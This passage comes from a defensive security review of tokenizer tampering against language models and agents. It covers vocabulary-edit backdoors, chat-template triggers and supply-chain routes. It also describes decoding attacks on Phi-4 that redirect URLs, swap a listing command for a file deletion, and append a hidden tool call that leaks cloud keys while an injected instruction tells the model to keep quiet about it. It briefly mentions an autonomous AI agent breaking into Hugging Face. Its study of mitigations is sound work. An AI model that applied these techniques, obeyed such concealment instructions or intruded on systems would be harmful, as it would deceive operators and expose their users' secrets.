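The researchers tested nine language models, three on each of three tasks. For each task, one model used a WordPiece tokenizer, one used byte-pair encoding and one used Unigram, which chooses the most probable split. The table gives the results for substitution. Success is the share of trigger-containing sentences for which the model gave the output the attacker wanted.

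| Task | Models | Triggers | Success | Loss on ordinary text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet | good, great | 78.1 to 84.4% | 0.31 to 1.16 points of AUC |
| Sentiment of customer reviews (SemEval 2014) | BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet | great, good, excellent | 81.1 to 86.5% | 0.62 to 0.84 points of AUC |
| Finding names in news articles | BERT, GPT-2, ALBERT | USDA, Reuters, World Cup | 100% | 0.13 to 0.24 points of F1 |
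| Translating news from English to German | BERT2BERT, mBART50, T5 | Bill, Hillary, Clinton | 100% | None |

AUC, which measures how well a classifier separates positive from negative examples (50% is guessing and 100% is perfect), fell by an average of 0.74 points. F1 combines the share of names a model finds with the share of its finds that are correct.

In one headline, the translation model mBART50 rendered "Hillary Clinton" as "Normale Person", German for "normal person". The rest of each affected sentence was still translated well, and BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation, fell by less than one point. BLEU didn't change on sentences without a trigger, because the altered tokenizer gives them the same IDs as before. So the AUC losses in the sentiment tests presumably come from sentences that contained an altered entry, including the partner words whose IDs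 had also changed.

Insertion succeeded on 70 to 97% of sentiment triggers, 80 to 92% of names and every translation, where it placed an insult before "Trump". It did more damage elsewhere, lowering AUC by 0.5 to 4.5 points, because the new fragments also appear in ordinary words. In the sentiment tests, inserting three words never worked better than inserting two.

Huang and colleagues tested no defences, but they suggest that the sites hosting models could authenticate publishers or run many test inputs through each upload to look for triggers. They add that this testing would be expensive and couldn't guarantee success.

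### Thirty-two film reviews

The 100% rates are less impressive than they look, because a model can't label "Reuters" as an organisation if the tokenizer never passes it "Reuters". Huang and colleagues explain the result the same way. Much the same applies to translation. These tests confirm that an edit takes effect with all three kinds of tokenizer, but they don't measure how hard the models are to mislead. The sentiment tests are more informative, since the model still receives the rest of the review and could reach the right label from that.

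The film-review result almost certainly rests on only 32 trigger inputs. The paper defines success as a share of *N* trigger inputs but never gives *N*. The three substitution rates, 78.13%, 81.25% and 84.38%, equal 25, 26 and 27 out of 32, and all 18 insertion rates for the same reviews are also multiples of 1/32. If *N* were 64, all 21 counts would have to be even, which is unlikely.

The 95% Wilson confidence interval for 26 successes in 32 is 65% to 91%. The best and worst models differ by two sentences, so the experiment can't show that one kind of tokenizer is more vulnerable than another.

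The customer reviews are better evidence. The smallest sample that produces all three of their rates is 297 sentences, with 241, 246 and 257 successes. If the sample was that size, the interval for the middle rate is 78% to 87%.

The paper also has no baseline for the trigger sentences. The unaltered model may have given some of them the attacker's label by mistake, and those still count as successes. The share of labels that the edit changed could therefore be several points lower than the success rate. The failures most likely occurred because the other words in the review outweighed the changed one.

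A bigger limitation is that the models are old. BERT and its relatives are small classifiers that have to output a label, whereas a chat model can reply to a strange instruction with a question about whether it is a mistake.

### What is known about chat models

There seems to be no published measurement of how often swapping one or two words misleads a current chat model. Recent work on attacks without retraining has concentrated on chat templates. A chat template is a short program, distributed with the tokenizer, that wraps each message in markers for the user's and the model's turns. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered the templates of 18 models, and factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average when a trigger phrase appeared. *BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of up to 100% in tests on nine models.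 These rates don't carry over to vocabulary edits, because a template can insert whole instructions, while a vocabulary edit changes only the tokens it covers. *Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, 2026) mentions that other researchers have modified tokenizers to change refusals and to increase token use.

The closest evidence comes from experiments on prompts. In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) replaced many of the words in a prompt according to a fixed rule, so that every "school" might become "apple". For comparison, they replaced the same words with a different random word each time, which left no rule to discover. Each prompt included 20 solved examples, from which a model could in principle work out the fixed rule.

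The film-review test replaced half of the vocabulary. Versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, OLMo and Gemma 2 with seven to nine billion parameters labelled 58 to 71% of the reviews correctly when the replacements were random and 63 to 74% when they followed a fixed rule. Guessing would give 50%. Across 16 combinations of model and task, the largest gain from a fixed rule over random replacement was 9.5 points, and three combinations showed no gain. More examples helped on one dataset, where Llama's gain rose from 4.7 points with five examples to 10.1 with fifty. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 gained no more from a fixed rule than the 8-billion version.

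So these models worked out only a little of a consistent substitution, though the unchanged words were often enough for a correct answer. Someone who alters one vocabulary entry leaves far more of the sentence intact than Fang and colleagues did, which should help the model. But an ordinary request includes no solved examples to reveal the swap. The models tested also date from 2024, and current ones are much more capable.

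Context helps more in some sentences than in others. If "river" replaced "hello" at the start of a message, a good model would probably treat it as a greeting anyway. "Allow all unauthorized users" is odd but grammatical, and the only clue is that people rarely want to admit unauthorized users. A capable model might ask for confirmation. "Deny all requests from this address" is equally plausible with "allow" in place of "deny", so even a very capable model couldn't tell which the user meant.

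### Changing the splits or the clean-up

An attacker can also change the input without touching the vocabulary's ID numbers. In *When Tokenizers Drift*, a post for the security company Trend Micro, Verma and Zhang altered the merge rules of five small models so that text broke into more tokens. Tokens per character rose by between 100% and 128%. GPT-2 went from 0.321 to 0.681 on English text.

That makes a paid service more expensive. Under their assumptions of 1,500 characters per request and $8 per million tokens, a thousand requests would cost $8.17 instead of $3.85. A context window (the most text a model can take in at once) of 4,000 tokens would hold about 5,900 characters instead of 12,500. Verma and Zhang write that Chinese and Hindi had larger percentage increases than English. In their GPT-2 figures, only the Chinese increase was larger, and only slightly, at 114% compared with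 112% for English. Hindi rose by 75%, but from a much higher starting level, to 1.53 tokens per character.

They also write that the model "answers normally" after such a change, which would make the edit hard to notice, but they measured only token counts, speed and projected cost, not the quality of the answers. *Say Anything but This* (2026) casts doubt on the claim, reporting that exchanging token IDs or altering merge rules without retraining typically degrades performance broadly. *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025) reports that unusual splits can also weaken a model's safety behaviour. An edit that doubles the token count of most text is therefore likely to affect the answers noticeably as well as raise the cost, though nobody has measured how quickly users would notice.

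An attacker can also alter the normalizer, the clean-up step. Verma and Zhang edited the normalizer in a copy of TinyLlama, a small chat model, and demonstrated a customer-service bot in which a harmless "yes" led to the download of a test file for antivirus software. They give no success rate, and the demonstration relied on a careless rule that ran any reply that looked like a command. It still shows that checking the vocabulary isn't enough to establish that a tokenizer file is safe. A normalizer works on raw text, so its rules can also affect words that don't have their own token.

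### Which words could change unnoticed

An edit to a very common word would ruin most conversations, so an operator would soon see that something was wrong. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, replaced every "the" in the replies of 19 open chat models with an odd word such as "canoe" while the models were still writing. Depending on the model, 62 to 97% of the replies became incoherent, repetitive or stuck on the odd word, and 12 to 48% still contained the correct answer.

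The replies would be little help in finding the cause. Fewer than one in a thousand stated that a word had been replaced, and those that mentioned the odd word usually explained it falsely. In one, Qwen2.5-14B treated "doormat" as a typing error in the user's question. Cetoli's rates apply only loosely to encoding attacks, because the altered words were in the model's own output. An altered tokenizer changes the user's text but not the token IDs of a reply while the model is generating it. The rates also rely on the judgments of three language models rather than people.

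Rare words have the opposite problem for an attacker. Suppose that a word occurs in a fraction *q* of requests and that the edit spoils a fraction *a* of those. Overall accuracy then falls by

Δ = *q* × *a*

If the word occurs in one request in a thousand and the edit causes wrong answers to 80% of those requests, accuracy falls by 0.08 percentage points. A test of 1,000 questions would contain about one affected question, so the loss would be hard to distinguish from ordinary errors. A service with 100,000 requests a day would still give about 80 wrong answers daily, though most of them might not matter.

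The danger is greatest for words that are rare in general tests but decide the outcome in one application. Huang and colleagues give the example of a recommendation service that stops recognising the title of one film. Similarly, "deny" is uncommon in everyday conversation, but an assistant that manages access rules may handle it all day. A fault affecting that word would be easier to notice there, but far more harmful until it was noticed. An attacker who edits a widely shared file can't know every application that will load it, so a targeted edit will do nothing in most of them. The operator of a single service is in a better position, because it can list the few words its decisions depend on, and those are the vocabulary entries most worth testing.

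## Judging what an altered vocabulary does to text coming out

An altered vocabulary file can also change a model's output. In a decoding attack, the model chooses the same token IDs it would have chosen anyway, but the tokenizer converts one of them into text that the attacker wrote. The damage depends on how that text is used. Someone reading a chat reply may notice an odd phrase and ignore it. But an agent, a model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as a web browser or a command line, passes its text to a program that often acts on it before anyone has read it.

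### After the model has chosen

*Detokenization Leaks* (2026), a paper on spying on local models through a computer's cache, uses the term "decode table" for the list that turns output IDs back into text. The main processor handles this table, while the model's weights typically stay on the graphics processor. If an attacker changes the table's entry for one ID, the text changes wherever the model chose that ID and nowhere else.

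Context sometimes helps a model recover from an encoding attack, but it can't help with a decoding attack within the same reply. The model continues from the token IDs it generated, not from the decoded text, so the alteration doesn't affect the rest of the reply. Many agent programs store the conversation as text and encode it again for the next step, so the altered words may then appear in the model's input as part of its own earlier turn. There seems to be no published test of how often models detect them.

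Programs also read very short outputs. Divyanshu's *Tokenizer Tampering*, the main source on decoding attacks, lists classification labels among the possible targets. Suppose a company screens messages with a model that answers with one of two single-token labels. If the vocabulary entry for the unfavourable label contains the text of the favourable one, the program reading the answer will let every message through, even though the model has judged each of them correctly.

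### Three edits to Phi-4

Divyanshu works for HiddenLayer, a company that sells security products for AI systems. In May 2026 he published three demonstrations on Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft. In each, he replaced the text of one entry in `tokenizer.json` and kept its ID the same.

The first edit redirected web addresses. Phi-4 has one token for the colon and two slashes after "https", and the edit made the tokenizer add the address of a proxy, a program that relays web traffic, whenever it decoded that token. Every address the model wrote therefore led to the proxy first. The proxy recorded the request and forwarded it to the original address, so the task still succeeded. HiddenLayer had earlier achieved the same redirection by altering a model's computational graph, the stored description of its calculations, which is much harder than editing a text file. In the published version,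 the proxy ran on the test machine, so the demonstration didn't show whether the redirected traffic would have got past a firewall.

The second edit replaced a shell command. A user asked the agent to list the files in a folder, and the model chose the token for the listing command, but the shell received a command to delete `.env`, a file where developers often keep passwords and keys.

For the third edit, Divyanshu chose the square bracket that closes Phi-4's list of tool calls. The altered entry contained a complete extra call before the bracket, so every legitimate call came with a second one. One version saved the name of the current user account to a file. A more harmful version sent the machine's environment variables, which are settings that programs can read, to an outside server. On the test machine, these included realistic keys for Amazon's cloud and OpenAI. The server's reply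 included an instruction to the model never to mention the extra call.

Divyanshu gives neither a number of trials nor a success rate. A rate would add little for the decoding step, because a table lookup returns the same text every time. The other steps are less certain, because the model has to choose the token, the agent's software has to accept the altered text, and the agent needs permission for the action. Concealing the extra call also depends on the model following an instruction from a web server, which a well-trained model might refuse. Divyanshu tested only one model in one permissive setup, so we can't tell from the result how often all these steps would succeed together.

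Some accounts also exaggerate how hard the attack is to notice. *Tampered Tokenizers* (Holmes, 2026), a consultancy's commentary on HiddenLayer's work, states that the model's conversational output stays completely normal. In the second demonstration, however, the model's success message named the deletion command, because the tokenizer altered the command there too. A user who read the message would have discovered the change, though only after the file was gone.

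Logs are also more useful in a decoding attack than in an encoding attack, because an agent that records each command as the shell receives it will record the attacker's command.

### Why punctuation is the more dependable target

An edit to "deny" or to a film title has no effect in most applications that load the file. Holmes points out that an attacker can avoid this problem by editing punctuation instead. Whatever the agent's task is, every full web address contains a colon and slashes, and every tool call written as a list ends with a bracket.

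A short calculation shows the difference. If a token occurs in a share *r* of an agent's tool calls, and the calls are independent, the chance that at least one of *m* calls contains it is

1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*m*</sup>

An altered entry for a command that appears in 5% of calls has a 64% chance of being used at least once in the first 20 calls, while an altered entry for a closing bracket takes effect on the first call because every call ends with one.

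Words also have substitutes. A model can list files with several different commands or a few lines of Python, and it may write the same command with or without a leading space, under different IDs. By contrast, the data format requires the bracket. However, a vocabulary may contain longer entries that join the bracket to a neighbouring symbol, and editing the single bracket doesn't affect those. Some model families also put markers around each tool call instead of using a list, so an edit designed for Phi-4 might do nothing elsewhere. Derivatives of Phi-4 are the most exposed because they normally keep both its tokenizer and its tool-call format.

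The same reliability makes the edit easy to notice. Closing brackets also occur in code lists, links and footnote marks, and each one would print the attacker's tool call on the user's screen. An altered address separator would show up in every link. HiddenLayer suggests that the proxy could return an instruction to mention only a site's name, which would hide the altered part, but this again depends on the model following the instruction. Users who talk to a model all day would probably notice such an edit quickly, while an agent that works overnight and writes only to other programs could run with it for much longer.

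### Which releases and services are affected

HiddenLayer reports that the attack works on models in the SafeTensors, ONNX and GGUF formats. For SafeTensors and ONNX, the attacker leaves the model file unchanged and edits `tokenizer.json`, which Hugging Face's tokenizer library loads alongside the model. For GGUF, the attacker edits the list of text pieces in the metadata. Divyanshu adds that fine-tuning does not regenerate the vocabulary, so derivative models would inherit the change.

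*Tokenzier backdoor*, a separate public demonstration by MediumIQ, supports the claim about GGUF. MediumIQ replaced one vocabulary entry in a tiny model with text of the same length, so that nothing else in the file moved. llama.cpp loaded the altered file without a warning and printed the new text. The digest of the whole file changed, but the digest of the weight data did not. An operator who checks a GGUF model should therefore hash the entire file.

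MediumIQ writes that the same edit works in Ollama, LM Studio and other programs that read this list, but reports testing it only in llama.cpp. The model had random weights and produced nonsense with or without the edit. The test shows that the software accepts an altered entry, but not whether an agent would act on one.

In *Hugging Face Packages Weaponized With a Single File Tweak*, published on the trade site Dark Reading on 12 May, Culafi (2026) reported that the attack affects only models that people run locally, not those used through Hugging Face's Inference API, because it relies on modifying local files. Hugging Face did not respond to Dark Reading's request for comment, so the article does not include the company's confirmation.

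"Locally" here covers a company's own servers as well as a laptop, and a company that downloads an altered model and offers it to customers passes the altered output on to all of them. The reason Culafi gives does not cover every attack, since the same article describes an attacker who uploads a poisoned model to a public repository. Any host that loaded the tokenizer from that repository would load the attacker's file. Customers of a hosted service are safe from changes to files on their own machines, but they still depend on where the host got its copy and whether it checked the file.

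### What ordinary limits on an agent would have stopped

The third demonstration worked only because the agent could run shell commands, read secrets in its environment and contact an outside server. Divyanshu doesn't report a test with any of these blocked. The table gives the likely effect of three common limits on each attack, inferred from how the attacks work because nobody seems to have tested the limits against them.

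| Attack | Narrow permissions | Network limits | Checks on the output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Redirected web address | Little effect if the agent may browse | A list of permitted sites blocks an outside proxy | A comparison with the site the task calls for catches it |
| Replaced shell command | Read-only access to the folder prevents the deletion | No effect | A list of permitted commands catches it, a syntax check does not |
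| Added tool call | An agent without a shell tool cannot run it | A block on unknown servers keeps the secrets in, though the call still runs | A limit of one call per step catches it, a syntax check does not |

Syntax checks are weak because, as Holmes notes, the altered text is still well formed. The extra tool call and the redirected address are both valid. A useful check has to compare the action with what the agent is supposed to do, and it has to examine the final text just before the program acts on it. Checking the token IDs would miss the alteration because they are still exactly the ones the model chose.

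Permissions are probably the most dependable of the three, since they work regardless of how the harmful command arose. Holmes recommends restricting both the tools an agent can call and the environment variables it can read. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), which lists tokenizer manipulation among several supply-chain risks, recommends running models in containers with as few privileges as possible. An agent that has no cloud keys in its environment can't leak them through an added call. If the agent needs a key, a separate program can hold it and attach it only to approved requests.

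Restricting an agent's permissions, limiting the sites it can reach and requiring human approval all leave gaps. An agent whose job includes deleting files needs permission to delete files, so a command swapped in by an altered vocabulary may still be allowed. A list of permitted sites often includes the machine's own address, which is where HiddenLayer's proxy ran. Human approval helps if the agent shows the complete decoded command, but people who approve hundreds of routine steps a day tend to stop reading them.

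Limits on the agent also don't protect a person who copies a command from a chat window into a terminal, because the command runs with that person's permissions.

### A tokenizer that raises the bill

An altered tokenizer can also do harm when every word of the output is correct. In 2025, Verma and Zhang described the higher cost caused by altered merge rules as a form of denial of service, because it can make a system too expensive to run. The extra tokens come from encoding the input. Decoding does not use merge rules, so a model that writes the same reply uses the same number of output tokens as before.

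Suppose that an agent reads 10,000 tokens of English documents and tool results for each task and writes 1,000 tokens. At Verma and Zhang's price of $8 per million tokens, a task costs

(10,000 + 1,000) × $8 / 1,000,000 = $0.088

With their altered GPT-2 tokenizer, the same English text takes about 2.12 times as many tokens. The input grows to 21,200 tokens and the cost becomes

(21,200 + 1,000) × $8 / 1,000,000 = $0.178

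At 1,000 tasks a day, the difference is about $2,700 over 30 days. Many providers charge more for output than for input, which would make the relative increase smaller.

This kind of inflation has a ceiling. GPT-2's tokenizer works on bytes, and an ordinary English character takes up one byte, so the worst possible edit produces one token per character, about 3.1 times the normal 0.321. Verma and Zhang give the example of "New York City!", which goes from 4 tokens to 14, one for each character. Most Chinese characters take three bytes, so Chinese text, at a normal 0.460 tokens per character, could rise by a factor of about 6.5. An operator who serves Chinese users therefore risks a larger increase than one who works only in English.

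Longer inputs also slow the system down. Verma and Zhang found that 95th-percentile tokenization time, the time within which 95% of requests finish, rose by 8 to 40% across five small models. This excludes the time the model takes to process the extra tokens. In a standard model, each token attends to all the tokens before it, so 2.12 times as many tokens require about 4.5 times as many comparisons. Much of the model's other work grows only in proportion to length, so the total slowdown lies between those two factors.

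Whoever runs the altered file bears the loss. A closed provider bills customers by its own token count, which a changed file on a customer's computer doesn't affect. Verma and Zhang also rate the risk to these customers as low. It is hard to see what an outsider would gain from the attack beyond causing expense. A dishonest host that runs open models and charges by the token would profit directly, so its customers have reason to check their bills, but there is no report of a host doing this.

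### The record of real incidents

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of a real attack that used an altered vocabulary file. The published examples all come from researchers or people who built demonstrations.

Attackers have come close to altering a vocabulary. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) reports scanning all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November and finding five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. Both accounts misused the chat template, which GGUF stores with the tokenizer's metadata, but did not alter the vocabulary.

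The account Mir2k hid a Windows program for spying on and controlling a computer after the last of the weights, where loading software doesn't read. It uploaded the models with clean templates and replaced them on 26 November, days after the first upload. The new templates contained an instruction for the model to open every reply with a command that would extract and start the hidden program. Loading the model did no harm, because a person had to copy the command and run it. The account timdedid targeted agents. When a user's message contained the words "What is", its template inserted a false system instruction to download a script and run it. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) notes that this works only if the user has given the agent permission to run commands.

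The "2400+ victims" in the title are 2,428 downloads, and Düzgün acknowledges that downloads don't equal people. Nobody knows how many machines the attackers infected. According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but a copy of one malicious file was still available from Ollama, another site for sharing models.

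Another campaign that month had even less to do with tokenizers. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises a report by the security company JFrog on a fake Llama model whose repository contained Python code for stealing credentials. The code ran if a user allowed the loading software to run code from the repository. JFrog found no real victims.

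In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system broke into Hugging Face and gained access to some internal data and several service credentials. An intruder with the right access could in principle replace files in many repositories at once, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models.

One likely reason for the lack of cases is that a chat template gives attackers more control. It can wait for a trigger phrase, whereas an altered vocabulary entry takes effect every time its token appears. Templates also have a longer record of testing. *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) describes trials with four programs for running models, and nothing similar exists for vocabulary edits. But unlike a malicious template, a decoding attack doesn't need the model to follow instructions, so it could become more attractive to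 attackers as models get better at refusing suspicious ones.

The other reason is that few people have looked. In May, HiddenLayer's Kasimir Schulz told Culafi that no free public scanner existed for this problem. *c4nary*, a free scanner for GGUF files, now has an optional mode that reads the whole vocabulary, mainly to find duplicate or lookalike chat markers. Its developers surveyed 192,032 repositories and analysed 137,698 chat templates. They found serious faults in 28 templates, apparently all from tests or research, but did not examine ordinary vocabulary entries. Düzgün's scanner likewise checks templates and the bytes after the weights, so both surveys could have missed an edit like HiddenLayer's in any of those repositories.

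## Tracing how an altered file would enter and spread

An altered tokenizer file does no harm until software loads it. Before then, it passes through a publisher's account, a public repository, often a conversion or quantization step, sometimes a container image (a package containing a program and its dependencies), and finally a folder on the machine that runs the model. Researchers and criminals have found ways into most of these stages, though the known cases involved payloads other than altered tokenizers. How many deployments a change reaches depends mainly on whether it is made before or after other people copy the file.

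### The publisher's account

Anyone who can write to a model's repository can replace its `tokenizer.json`. Programs do this with Hugging Face access tokens, which work like passwords and are unrelated to token IDs. Developers sometimes publish them by accident in their code. *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* (Lanyado, 2023) reports that the security company Lasso searched GitHub and Hugging Face for exposed access tokens and found 1,681 that still worked. Of these, 655 let the holder change files, including 77 that gave this access to an organisation's files. Lasso gained write access to the accounts behind Llama 2, Pythia and Bloom, three families of base models, and created a repository named "test" in Meta's Llama account to prove it.

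Meta, Google, Microsoft and many other owners cancelled their keys on the day Lasso told them. Until then, anyone who found the right key could have changed a vocabulary entry in an original repository, under a name that users already trusted.

A model's name can also pass to a new owner without theft. Hugging Face identifies a model by its account name and model name, and anyone can register an account name after its owner deletes the account. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) tested this risk for Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. They looked for deleted account names among the models that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry offered for deployment. They registered one from each catalogue and uploaded their own model under the old model name. When the cloud service deployed it, they gained access to the environment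 where it ran. They also found thousands of open-source projects that refer to names a stranger could register.

Users may get no warning of such a takeover. If an owner deletes the account, the model disappears and programs that depend on it fail. But if the owner first moves the model to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, and those programs keep working. If a stranger later registers the old name, the same requests fetch the stranger's model. Google now scans daily for models whose owners have left and blocks their deployment. Saraf and Balassiano wrote in September 2025 that the underlying risk remained.

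### Look-alike repositories

An attacker who can't get into a publisher's account can imitate it. In May 2026, a repository named Open-OSS/privacy-filter copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model almost word for word but added an instruction to run a script. On Windows, the script downloaded a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the function that started the download was named as if it checked the files' integrity.

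The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names that followed one of two machine-generated patterns. The download count is therefore weak evidence of how many victims there were, and a repository's popularity is a poor test of whether it is genuine.

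HiddenLayer found nearly the same script in six repositories from another account. The repositories had names resembling popular models and derivative releases, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and a GGUF version of Qwen3.6. This kind of imitation is easy because people looking for a smaller version of a known model expect to find it under an unfamiliar account.

A look-alike model with real weights and one altered vocabulary entry would probably last longer than one that comes with a script for users to run, because it would work as a model. It would reach only the people who chose it and anyone who built on their versions. The genuine model and its derivatives would not be affected.

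### Conversion and quantization

Hugging Face offered a service that converted models from an older PyTorch format, which can contain executable code, to SafeTensors, which cannot. The service had to load the old file first, which ran any code inside it. In February 2024, HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* showed that a specially prepared model could run code in the live service and contact an outside server from there.

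That code could also have read the password of SFconvertbot, the official account that proposed converted files to repository owners, but HiddenLayer stopped before taking it. A thief with the password could have proposed changes to any repository on the site under the bot's name. Anyone could request a conversion of any public model. The bot had made 42,657 contributions by then, and repository owners at Google and Microsoft had accepted its proposals.

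A repository owner might have noticed an altered tokenizer in a proposal to convert weights, since that conversion doesn't require changing `tokenizer.json`. Conversion to GGUF, which often accompanies quantization, provides no such clue because the converter always writes the vocabulary into the new file.

### Container builds and local caches

A container build installs software packages and may also download a model. Tampering with either affects every machine that starts from the finished image. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) mentions an attack on the software for YOLO, a family of image-recognition models. The attackers changed two files that download and load models, so that the software ran cryptocurrency-mining malware first. Any container build that installed the altered package would have included the malware, and malicious code in those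 files could just as easily rewrite a tokenizer.

Nguyen and colleagues also traced 16,977 models that a security database had flagged as unsafe. They found 111 code repositories that mention at least one of these models and publish packages. These repositories publish 185 packages, most of them container images. This figure is an upper limit on how many images contain a flagged model, because a project that mentions a model may not include the model's files in its image. The image may contain only the model's name and download the files when it starts, in which case it will also pick up later changes to them.

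The last stop is the user's own machine, where Hugging Face's software keeps downloaded files in a cache folder. NVIDIA's AI Red Team points out that someone who can write to this folder can edit the tokenizer there or make the software use a different folder. A script in the startup directory of Jupyter, a program for interactive coding, could repeat the edit whenever a user opened a notebook. The team describes these as possible routes, not incidents. Such a change would affect one computer, or every computer that shares the cache.

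Even an intact file can give the wrong token IDs if the software misreads it. PyPI (2026), the main distribution site for Python packages, lists an October release of Tokenicer, a tool for loading tokenizers, that corrects a fault with DeepSeek-R1 models built on Llama. When users loaded these models from a local folder, the software rebuilt the tokenizer without the splitting behaviour that the file prescribed, so every word lost the space in front of it. Comparing digests would not have exposed this fault, because the file itself was intact.

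### Copies and references

Most derivative repositories contain their own copy of the tokenizer, so later changes to the original don't affect it. For example, p-e-w's *phi-4-heretic*, a modified version of Microsoft's Phi-4, has its own 7.15 MB `tokenizer.json`.

Adapters and many scripts refer to the base repository instead. Nguyen and colleagues quote a program that loads a base model by name and then loads an adapter on top of it. Programs like this usually get the tokenizer from the base repository too, although some adapter publishers include a copy. The only reliable way to tell where the tokenizer comes from is to check which name the script uses to load it.

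A copy keeps any faults the original had when it was copied. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a popular sentiment classifier that scanners had flagged because its file format can run code. Of its 24 fine-tuned versions, only four had moved to SafeTensors.

Saraf and Balassiano warn that software that loads a model by name automatically fetches the latest version unless the developer pins a revision. Publishers update their repositories after release, often without saying so. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, a 2024 study of such updates, found that about a third of models had changes to their weight files. Publishers marked only 3,471 of all the changes it examined with a version identifier in the model's name.

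A change made to a tokenizer file before anyone copies it reaches every deployment that descends from that file. A later change reaches only deployments that load the base repository by name without pinning a revision, and any copies people make while the altered file is there.

A tokenizer altered before its release reaches every downstream user who pulls the model. Divyanshu writes that this is true of any single upload, and Holmes writes much the same, but an intruder who breaks into the account of an established model reaches far fewer people, because the existing copies stay clean.

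The `tokenizer.json` of Mistral AI's Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Instruct-2503 had the wrong splitting rule, a harmless example of a fault that was present before others built on the model. When the word "The" appeared in single quotation marks, the file split it into "T" and "he". In the discussion *Fixing Mistral-Common vs Hugging Face Tokenizer Mismatch*, a Mistral employee estimates that the error affected less than 1% of tokens. The employee also says that anyone who trained from this model with Hugging Face's tokenizer before Hugging Face's software included a correction had loaded a broken tokenizer.

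The correction had to reach many separate files. NewReleases' *pypi transformers 4.57.2* describes a release of Hugging Face's Transformers library that fixes the problem for some Mistral tokenizers. In July 2026, more than a year after the model appeared, Tokenicer added an automatic fix for affected tokenizers of the Mistral family, including the one in the Laguna S 2.1 model. Software that checks for the bad rule can also raise false alarms. One user in Mistral's discussion complained of seeing the warning thousands of times while using a Llama 3 tokenizer.

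### An example with 1,000 deployments

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 deployments descend from one base model. Of these, 600 use a copy of the tokenizer in a derivative's repository, 300 load it from the base repository without pinning a revision, and 100 pin a revision from the day of release.

If the file was already altered at release, all 1,000 deployments load the altered version. Pinning doesn't help, because the pinned revision contains the change too. If an intruder alters the file a month later, the change reaches the 300 unpinned deployments when they next download the file. The 700 pinned deployments keep the original.

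If *N* is the number of deployments and *u* is the share of them that load by name without pinning, a change made at release reaches all *N*, and a later change reaches at most *uN*. The table shows the results for different shares.

| Mix of deployments | Own copy | By name, unpinned | Pinned | Reached by a later change | Still faulty after the base publisher repairs a fault from release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
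| Starting example | 600 | 300 | 100 | 300 | 700 |
| Mostly adapters | 200 | 700 | 100 | 700 | 300 |
| Mostly quantized copies | 850 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 950 |
| Half of the unpinned users start pinning | 600 | 150 | 250 | 150 | 850 |

Timing has the largest effect on the two totals, followed by the unpinned share. Whether the remaining deployments use a copy or a pinned revision doesn't change either total. A real family can resemble any of these rows. The granite-3.1 family that Laufer and colleagues traced is closest to the third row, because most of its direct derivatives are quantized copies.

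The last two columns always add up to 1,000 because the arrangements that block a later attack also block a later repair. If the base publisher corrects a fault that was there from the start, the 300 unpinned deployments receive the correction at their next download, but somebody has to update each of the other 700. Anyone who pins a revision therefore needs to check it first and watch for corrections afterwards.

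A later change also takes time to spread. Suppose that each unpinned deployment downloads the file at random moments, on average once every *r* days, and that the altered file stays online for *t* days. The expected number of deployments that receive it is

*uN*(1 − e<sup>−*t*/*r*</sup>)

If the altered file is online for two days, it reaches about 259 of the 300 deployments if they download it daily on average, but only about 19 if they download it monthly. Services that start new containers many times a day are the most exposed, because a new container often starts with an empty cache. A laptop that works offline may never download the altered file.

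The example leaves out two ways copies can still receive a bad file. If 50 new deployments copy the tokenizer during those two days, they keep the altered version after the base publisher restores the original. An attacker could also alter the 600 existing copies through the accounts of the people who made them. If those copies come from 60 derivatives with ten deployments each, a stolen key to one derivative's account could affect ten deployments. To reach more, an attacker has to get into several accounts or tamper with the base model before the copying starts.

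Nobody seems to have measured how often developers pin a model revision. Nguyen and colleagues come closest. They looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files that refer to flagged models and found none that checks a model's digest or origin. But their method kept only frequent patterns and removed most text values from the code before the search. A pinned revision is a text value, so the study can't show how many developers use one. Hugging Face's documentation recommends pinning, but its software doesn't require it, so the unpinned share is probably large.

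### What an attacker gains by choosing the tokenizer

Anyone who can edit a tokenizer can often also alter the weights or add malicious code, so it is unclear whether the tokenizer adds any risk of its own. A stolen key, a re-registered name or a look-alike repository gives an attacker control over every file. Someone who can place scripts in a user's Jupyter startup directory can already run programs as that user. The attackers behind the fake privacy filter and the YOLO malware used malicious code, which let them do far more than an altered vocabulary would have.

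The tokenizer does have some advantages for an attacker, as the comparison below shows.

| What the attacker changes | Effort | What scanners look for | Size of the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One vocabulary entry | Editing one string in a text file | Few tools examine ordinary entries | A few characters or one line |
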